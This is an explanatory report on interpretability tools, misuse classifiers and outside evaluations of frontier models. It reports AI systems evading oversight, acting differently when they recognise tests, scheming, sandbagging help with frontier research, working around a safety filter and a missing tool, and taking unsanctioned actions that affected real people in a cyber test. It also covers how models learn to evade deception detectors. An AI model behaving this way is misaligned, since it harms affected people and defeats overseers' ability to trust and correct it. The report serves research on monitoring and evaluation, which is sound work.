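Researchers can judge an optimizer by how well it lowers a model's loss, but they have no agreed score for interpretability tools, which they use to find out what a network represents internally. Developers use these tools mostly to check models rather than to train them. Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors all draw on work done outside the large companies, and Anthropic or Google has documented using each of them. All three work on activations, the numbers a network computes in each layer as it processes a token.

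### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, working at the University of Montreal with Canadian public funding, introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They wanted to know what each layer of a network contributes, and found that a simple classifier could separate categories more easily the deeper it looked. If h is the list of activations for a token, a probe calculates

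p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns any number into a probability. The probe learns one weight for each number in h, plus the constant b, from examples labelled y = 1 or y = 0:

loss = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

The model itself doesn't change. For 4,096 activations, the probe has 4,097 parameters.

A probe can detect only what someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites h as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognizable concept. With the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) and the usual choice of functions, the steps are

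z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, z contains the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the attempt to reconstruct h. Training minimizes

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The second term, known as an L1 penalty, keeps most features at zero, but it also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of the others. If a single feature should have a strength of 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss (1 − z)² + 0.2z is lowest at z = 0.9. Problems of this kind led Google DeepMind researchers to redesign the autoencoder in 2024, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

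The origin of sparse autoencoders is harder to trace. According to *Position* (2025), researchers were training them on images by 2011. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who worked outside the large developers, applied them to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Anthropic published similar work weeks later, so it had almost certainly begun working on the method before their paper appeared. Cunningham later joined Anthropic.

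The 2023 paper describes an "ambitious dream" of listing all of a model's features to guarantee that it won't do anything dangerous, such as deceive people. Developers have not disclosed anything close to that since.

Steering vectors change a model's behavior instead of just reading its state. Alexander Turner and colleagues published one version in 2023, and later that year Andy Zou and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published a broader set of techniques called representation engineering. The simplest recipe runs the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model is working:

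v = h(first prompt) − h(second prompt), h′ = h + cv

A positive c strengthens the concept that separates the prompts, and a negative c suppresses it.

### Audits of Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published that September, was the company's first to include such tools among its evaluations. Anthropic used them to address the concern that the model might have behaved well only because it had noticed it was being tested. In 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files, the model never did so, but in over 80% of its answers it said that the situation looked like a test.

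Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early post-training version with the final one. Several of the features that had become more active in the scenarios were related to fake or fictional content. The company then suppressed these and similar features, along with vectors derived from contrasting prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

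Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. The rate of misbehavior rose from zero to 1–5% for some vectors and to 8–9% for the most effective ones. Ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehavior, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the model. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering. In a different test, about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero whatever Anthropic suppressed.

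Anthropic's steering experiment is good evidence that recognizing a test sometimes kept the model honest, but it doesn't provide a corrected rate of misbehavior. Anthropic had tuned the steering strength to get visible effects, and 8–9% was the highest result from 14 vectors. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a commentary on interpretability research, therefore reads too much into the result when it calls 8% a more believable misalignment score than zero.

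Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes using sparse autoencoders during training as well. The company sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which the activity of a feature linked to deception, cheating or another listed concern exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded innocent ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. Staff then reviewed the worst transcripts.

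In one of these transcripts, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature that Anthropic had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution worked, but rewarding it could have taught the model to ignore restrictions. A developer that finds such an episode can fix the tool, drop the episode, or change the instructions the model trains under, as in inoculation prompting.

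The Mythos Preview audit also tried to measure how often the model was aware of being tested without saying so. Anthropic trained a version of the model to describe activations in words. Of the model's turns in automated audits, 7.6% showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from the company's own coding sessions, the figure was roughly 0.3%. These rates are uncertain because Anthropic warns that the descriptions can include invented details. A simple probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

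Labels on features can also suggest more than the evidence supports. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "is aware" that its occasional reckless actions are transgressive. A case in the earlier card is a reason for caution about that claim. When a safety filter blocked Mythos Preview and the model planned a workaround, features for secrecy and policy violations became active, but the descriptions in words suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. The features showed that the model represented a rule and a way around it, but not that it judged the action to be wrong.

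Anthropic has continued this work in later cards. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, meaning that awareness of testing appeared to shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted single turns and didn't require an effect on behavior.

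cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes what the model does, or in which direction. The objection is a strong one, because the Sonnet 4.5 experiments measured just that. Without it, a reader can't tell whether 43% should lower confidence in the audit slightly or a great deal.

### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

An audit can tolerate false alarms because staff review the results, but a filter on live traffic has to be right almost every time and use very little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter, which Anthropic designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham led the design of the filter's probe.

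The probe reads the activations of every layer while Claude writes its answer. Training it was tricky because the labels covered whole conversations. If a conversation turns harmful at the end, an ordinary loss would also punish the probe for rating the harmless beginning as harmless. Anthropic therefore averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position t by how harmful it looked:

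loss = Σ_t w_t × (usual probe loss at t), w_t = e^(s_t) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

Here s_t is the average score at position t. If a harmful conversation has three positions, with scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last receives 99.8% of the weight, so the loss barely penalizes the probe for the low scores at the first two. But if a harmless conversation contains one high score, that score dominates the loss, which is appropriate when a single high score is enough to block an answer.

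When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A "serious jailbreak" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals in production |
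|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Replacing the small classifier with a probe cut the computation required by a factor of eight, because the probe reuses numbers that Claude has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

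The evidence for better protection is much weaker. At the rate of the two systems before the probe, 198,000 attempts would produce an expected 1.7 serious jailbreaks, so finding only one could easily be luck. The refusal rate of 0.05% is also less impressive than it looks beside the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025 for its original system, because the table shows that both systems immediately before the probe refused fewer requests.

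The production figures come from a month of "shadow deployment" that ended on 1 January 2026. In such a trial, a system normally scores real conversations without blocking any. During that month, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. But according to the paper, Anthropic does use the system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is direct evidence that the method has been adopted for deployment monitoring.

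### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind published its own account the same month, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which often resemble ordinary security work. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with Gemini models prompted to classify each request.

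The table shows error rates for three of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. The first column is the share of harmless coding requests that each flagged, and the other columns are the shares of attacks that each missed.

| Classifier | Harmless requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
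|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The plain linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages over the whole text. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +10 each and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each. The average is −0.999, so the prompt looks harmless. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but even small weights on so many harmless tokens can outweigh the attack. The best design in the table calculates a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest, so text outside that window can't lower the score.

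The team could also have trained on long prompts, but that would have raised the training cost 22-fold. A better design trained on short prompts achieved similar accuracy.

Much of that design came from recent outside work. Kramár and colleagues credit the attention probe to a 2025 paper by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, and the sliding window to a paper by Alex McKenzie and colleagues. Joshua Engels, who co-wrote the Gemini paper, was also one of the two lead authors of Kantamneni's paper. They did that work under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The attention probe therefore came only partly from outside Google DeepMind, and it shows how a method can reach a company along with a person.

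A 0.7% false alarm rate would flag 7,000 of every million harmless requests, which is too many to refuse but few enough to check again. The team used the probe for clear cases and sent uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much. Neither the probe nor Flash stops a determined attacker, since the probe missed over 40% of the attacks disguised as stories and Flash missed a fifth.

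The paper reports that these findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. It doesn't identify the design Google deployed, so the error rates in the table may not be those of the live system.

Outsiders are now also working on the engineering needed to run probes on live traffic. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software in which probes that only observe run alongside the model and drop data if they fall behind, rather than slowing the answer, while probes that can block an answer run before the next token appears.

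### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In a 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the same team announced that they were giving this research lower priority. They had tested whether classifiers built on autoencoder features could detect harmful intent in kinds of prompts the classifiers hadn't been trained on. These classifiers did worse than linear probes on the original activations, and the team called such probes "really good and cheap".

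The team had also seen disappointing results in other applications, such as removing knowledge from a model, which gave it more reason to abandon the method than a single failure would have. The Kantamneni paper that introduced the attention probe was mainly a test of sparse autoencoders. It covered difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data, and *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the autoencoders didn't consistently beat simpler methods there either.

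Later work points to a possible cause. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should recover. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. Real activations may differ from the artificial ones, but the same test can't be run on them because nobody knows a language model's true features.

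*Position* gives the main reply, which is that these tests evaluate the method on the wrong task. If researchers already know which concept they want to detect, they can label examples and train a probe. Sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for.

Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 supports this reply. Comparing two versions of the model showed that features for fake content had become more active, which nobody had to guess in advance. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview supports it less well, because Anthropic started from a list of concepts, such as deception, for which it could have trained probes. Comparing probes with the autoencoder on the same transcripts would show whether the autoencoder added anything.

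Google's team has since proposed judging interpretability tools by their performance on practical tasks that serve as proxies for safety. *Balancing rigor and utility* supports the change but asks how researchers would notice if a task stopped reflecting what they care about. This can easily happen. In the Gemini work, the attention probe did nearly as well on short attacks as the version with a sliding window, and only tests on long prompts showed that it was unusable.

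### From audits to deployment

Probes, the older tool, took over nine years to go from publication to a disclosed role in guarding a frontier model, while sparse autoencoders took two years to reach a system card. But probes were adopted for a more demanding job, which hardly existed before companies had models capable enough to make them worry about misuse for weapons and hacking.

Probes are well suited to blocking a known kind of misuse because a company can collect labelled examples, train a probe to detect that misuse, and measure how often the probe errs. With an autoencoder, the company would first have to find features that happen to match its policy.

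The amount of computation probably matters too. The feature numbers in the Sonnet 4.5 card run past one million. Calculating a million features from 4,096 activations takes about 8 billion operations per token, as much as running a separate model with 4 billion parameters, while a probe on the same activations takes about 8,000. A company that needs only one known feature can calculate it with as little computation as a probe, but it is then using a probe that nobody trained for the task, and the Google results suggest that a trained one would be better.

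Steering vectors nearly reached deployment by another route. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would sometimes, without telling the user, give less effective help with developing frontier models. The model's *System Card*, as quoted by readers on the forum Hacker News, listed steering vectors, altered prompts and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (a family of methods that includes LoRA) as possible means. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism, the company changed the policy within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card. Such requests now go to an older model, and users can see when this happens. Critics objected to the hidden interference, so the episode provides little evidence about whether steering would have worked.

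### Training on what a detector finds

None of these uses settles whether a developer should train a model directly on interpretability signals, for example by lowering its reward whenever a deception probe activates. No frontier developer appears to have disclosed doing this in core training. Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview card that it "never used feature activations as a direct training signal".

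The card adds that Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the features had revealed. Benchmarks that influence training decisions count as part of core training, so this monitoring does too. Sparse autoencoders have therefore affected how at least one frontier model was trained, though only through people's decisions.

The case against training a model on a deception probe's score is that it could ruin the probe as a detector. If a developer adds a penalty that grows with the score, w · h + b, the quickest way to reduce the penalty is to move the activations h away from the direction w. Training can do this by making the model less deceptive, or by shifting its representation of deception into one of the thousands of other directions that the probe doesn't read. The score would fall in either case, so the developer could no longer rely on a low score as evidence that the model isn't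 deceptive.

Experiments suggest that this danger is real but depends on the training setup. In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of the nonprofit FAR.AI tested it by using a lie detector to influence which answers a model learned to prefer. Some models trained with GRPO learned to evade the detector and deceived over 85% of the time, but GRPO produced honest models when the detector was more accurate or the penalty for drifting from the starting model was stronger. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. This fits the argument, since a model that learns only from a fixed set of answers is less likely to find one that evades the detector.

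Supporters of such training can therefore reply that a good detector, used with restraint, may do more good than harm. A developer could also train against one detector and keep others for audits. That works only if the detectors fail in different ways, because a model that learns to evade one might also evade similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers did, which is mildly encouraging. But they tested this on attacks written by people, not on a model under pressure to avoid detection.

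Researchers who build probes are interested in using probe scores as a training signal. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists this as a possibility among its plans, and describes robustness against models that try to evade monitoring as an open question.

Developers already select against their detectors whenever they fix what an audit finds and run the audit again, but this creates far weaker pressure than training against a detector. Choosing the best of eight versions of a model by a detector's reading passes on at most three bits of information about the detector. A training run with a million episodes and a yes-or-no detector result for each could pass on up to a million bits, so the model could learn much more about what the detector misses.

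## Outside evaluations in model development and release decisions

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, most evaluations don't require access to a model's internals, so an outside group can write one and any developer can run it. Some developers use the result to decide how to train the model, while others only report it in an announcement.

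### Four uses of the same test

During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test them to decide which one to continue from and which data or settings to keep. The test is then part of core training, as the benchmarks for Olmo 3 were, because a different test could have led the engineers to choose a different checkpoint. But small differences in scores are mostly noise. Suppose two checkpoints get different results on 50 of 500 tasks, and one solves 28 of those while the other solves 22. The first leads by 1.2 percentage points, but two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much about half the time. A benchmark of this size can therefore guide only decisions that have fairly large effects on performance.

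Engineers can also use an evaluation as a template for training tasks. If a program can check the answers, they can collect thousands of similar tasks and reward the model for passing the checks, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training on these tasks shapes the model much more than choosing between checkpoints does, because the checks influence every weight update.

Before release, a developer may use evaluation results to decide whether a model is safe enough to ship and what safeguards it needs. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that nine cover when to run evaluations and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Results used this way change the model only if they are bad enough that the developer goes back to training.

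The developer may also publish the score to advertise the model. Publishing it does not change the finished weights, but staff who know that customers will compare scores on that test have a reason to raise the model's score during training. Outsiders rarely learn whether they did, and a score in a release announcement shows only that the developer ran the test.

### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, has served all four purposes. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, published it in October 2023. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) on the code-sharing site GitHub that a programmer later resolved with a pull request (a proposed code change).

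The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after the original fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after that fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, solved 1.96% of the problems. SWE-bench was hard, used real code and needed no human graders, which is a rare combination. But its coverage was narrow. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 850 problems from the web framework Django and 386 from the mathematics library SymPy, which together make up 54% of the test.

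Some problems were also unfair, because their tests required details that the issue didn't mention. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three checking each one independently, and in August 2024 it released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on this version and 16% on the original. The release came ten months after the Princeton paper, so OpenAI took at most that long to adopt the benchmark. As with DPO, a company paid to make a university's idea easier to use.

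Other developers soon reported scores on the new version.

| Disclosed | Developer | Model | SWE-bench Verified | Months after OpenAI's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | 33.2% | 0 |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 49.0% | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.8% | 4 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | 4 |
| July 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 65.8% | 11 |
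| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 74.9% | 12 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 15 |

These scores aren't strictly comparable, because companies chose their own software for letting the model search files and run commands. The benchmark's team addressed this in February 2026 by running current models with the same small agent program. Willison welcomed having results that the labs hadn't reported themselves.

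### From a test to a training environment

A SWE-bench problem includes everything reinforcement learning needs: a task, working code and an automatic check. The Princeton group had already collected about 19,000 more issues and fixes from 37 other projects and used them to fine-tune two open models with LoRA. That collection had no runnable tests, so engineers couldn't use it to reward working code.

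Academic groups supplied the missing training tasks. In December 2024, researchers at Berkeley, other universities and Apple released SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 tasks with runnable tests. SWE-smith followed in April 2025, from a team that included several of SWE-bench's creators. It puts new bugs into working code so that engineers don't have to find real ones. It produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. An open model with 32 billion parameters, trained on successful attempts at such tasks, scored 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

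Frontier developers have described using similar environments in their own core training. Moonshot reported in July 2025 that it trained Kimi K2 on GitHub issues and pull requests with runnable tests. In its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek described essentially the same rule as SWE-bench, keeping a task only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none. The two reports came 21 and 26 months after the Princeton paper, about twice as long as OpenAI took to adopt the test itself. The longer delay isn't surprising, since a company can run a finished test in days but has to build thousands of environments before it can train in them.

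Both reports directly prove that tasks of this kind entered core training. The link to Princeton is an inference, because programmers were pairing bugs with tests long before SWE-bench and a company could have arrived at the same design independently. But both companies reported SWE-bench scores for these models, so they certainly knew the design, and those scores gave them a reason to train on similar tasks.

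### OpenAI abandons two coding tests

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen by only 6 points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

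They found serious flaws in 82 of these problems (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required details of one particular solution. The tests for one problem, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One SymPy fix had resolved three issues, but the model was told about only one. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws. A model that solved everything except these 82 problems would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% left very little room for honest improvement.

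Some models had also seen the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and found that each could, in some cases, recite part of a problem or its fix. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one Django fix from the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem didn't mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

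The problems came from public code, which many developers use for pre-training, so SWE-bench had also entered training by a route that probably nobody intended. Models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it. OpenAI's examples don't show how much this raised any company's score. Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, where it reports results for the 484 problems that run reliably on its own systems.

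OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too. AI agents working with a human researcher flagged 200 tasks, and a separate team of engineers flagged 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

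The top score of 80.3% is itself a sign of trouble. It means the best model passed about 587 tasks, but even by the lower count of flawed tasks, only 531 were sound. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents had flagged. Weak tests that could accept an incomplete fix may account for about 30 of these, but the model passed at least 26 or so others despite different flaws, perhaps by guessing what the tests required.

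OpenAI says its evaluation results inform deployment and safety decisions, so these audits matter for more than advertising. Overly strict tests can make a model look less capable than it is, which could lead a company to release it with too few safeguards. Leaked answers can make a model look more capable than it is, and a company could then hold back a model that is safe.

### METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute

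Outside bodies also test models for dangerous abilities and behavior. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, published in March 2025. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each task, has a model try the same tasks, and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = σ( β [ log₂ h − log₂ t ] )

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of one hour and β = 0.6, a model would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour ones. These lengths are human times, and the model may finish a one-hour task in minutes. METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months.

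Apollo Research, a British organization, tests whether models deceive people or undermine oversight. It gives a model a goal and leaves clues that the model's developers plan to interfere, then watches what the model does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests for several risks, including models helping with cyberattacks. The table shows five evaluations by these groups. The results for o1, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 appear in those models' system cards.

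| Model | Tested by | Access | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Apollo | Model before release, without its raw reasoning | Tried to disable oversight in 5% of runs of one test | Release went ahead |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo | An early version | Schemed so often that Apollo advised against deploying it | Anthropic released a later version |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Model and its reasoning before release | Time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes | Release went ahead |
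| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | Programming interface and a little extra information | Probably can't fully automate research projects lasting weeks | Release went ahead |
| Claude Mythos 5, August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Model without its cyber safeguards | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs | Both sides changed their practices |

Apollo's test of an early version of Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of an outside result preceding a change to a model. Apollo advised against using that version, even within Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its own tests had found behavior similar to what Apollo saw, and that it had largely fixed the problem before release. Apollo's advice may have added urgency, but Anthropic would probably have retrained the model anyway.

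These tests are also becoming less informative. METR gave Mythos 5 only 38 tasks, chosen from its hardest, and reported that they weren't enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Its judgment that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend relied partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. By November, METR researchers had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

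Apollo has a different problem, which is that models may recognize that they are being tested, as Anthropic also found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of the model for this reason. METR (2026) raised the same concern in March in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

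The UK institute has also influenced how others build their tests. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for writing and running evaluations. An engineer supplies the tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a scoring rule, and Inspect runs a model through them and records each step. Anthropic built Petri, its open-source tool for automated audits, on Inspect and released it in October 2025. The institute had already used an early version of Petri in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Inspect saves developers work and makes tests easier to share and repeat, but developers still choose the questions.

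### An outside test that changed practice

The institute's test of Mythos 5 had more visible consequences than most. The model had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, and the institute had given it internet access, as was standard at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

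The institute published its findings on 4 August and no longer provides internet access by default. Anthropic had reported three similar incidents of its own days earlier. By the end of the month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had made in response to both the institute's findings and its own incidents. The findings therefore affected how Anthropic works, but they came about two months after METR's pre-release test, too late to affect the original release decision.

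Preparing records for outside reviewers can uncover problems before the reviewers read them. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company later gathered transcripts for METR and discovered a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Outside evaluations can also create risks. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake.

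### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. METR reviewed that part of the report on 20 October.

METR's best guess was that the rating was right, but it disagreed with Anthropic about why. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker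 than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

If METR is right about the reason for the rating, the rating could soon be out of date, because each new model is more capable. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this. Any outside review that ends in agreement carries this risk, since the company can quote the conclusion and leave out the reasoning.

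The terms of the review limited what it could achieve. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its own review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing from Anthropic. The review appeared two months after the report and about four months after METR's pre-release test of Mythos 5, too late to affect Anthropic's decision to release that model.

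An earlier review seems to have had more effect, though on a document rather than a model. In May, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version as METR's updated review anticipated.

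METR had far more access for its next review, in November, of the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could speed up its competitors. Readers therefore have to take the November assessment largely on trust, whereas the October review was shallower but complete.

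Some critics think METR can't act as a real check in either case. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and holds no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The point about authority is hard to dispute, but the one about independence is weaker, because METR published severe criticism in October even though Anthropic could have stopped it. But allowing the criticism did Anthropic little harm, because the reviewers also endorsed its rating.

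### Easy to run, harder to be bound by

Evaluations are probably the easiest outside work for a developer to adopt. Running one requires no change to the model or the training software, and a disappointing result wastes only the time spent on it. Competition also encourages adoption, because once a few companies report a score, leaving it out looks like admitting a poor one. Three of OpenAI's rivals reported results on SWE-bench Verified within four months, faster than any of them could have planned and completed a pre-training run with a new optimizer.

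The argument that such adoption is shallow is that developers make the decisions. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, later told the field to stop using them, recommended a replacement and then withdrew that recommendation. Its audits were careful and its reasons good, but a benchmark that began at a university ended up depending heavily on one company's judgment. For safety tests, developers' control is official policy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members choose when and how deeply to involve outside assessors, and that these assessments don't replace internal work.

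Each argument is right about a different use of evaluations. SWE-bench had a deep influence because it tested work that customers pay for, which gave companies a strong reason to build similar training tasks. Few customers pay extra for a better result on a deception test. A company would also be unwise to train directly on Apollo's scenarios, because the model might learn to recognize them instead of becoming more honest. Safety tests therefore have to influence companies mostly through release decisions, where outsiders have the least power.

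Timing further limits the influence of outside evaluations, since developers often use new models internally before releasing them. METR tried to address this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were already using internally. An outside evaluation could more credibly be said to influence a release if the developer stated beforehand which result would stop the release and let the evaluator choose the tests.

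## Outside alignment methods in training

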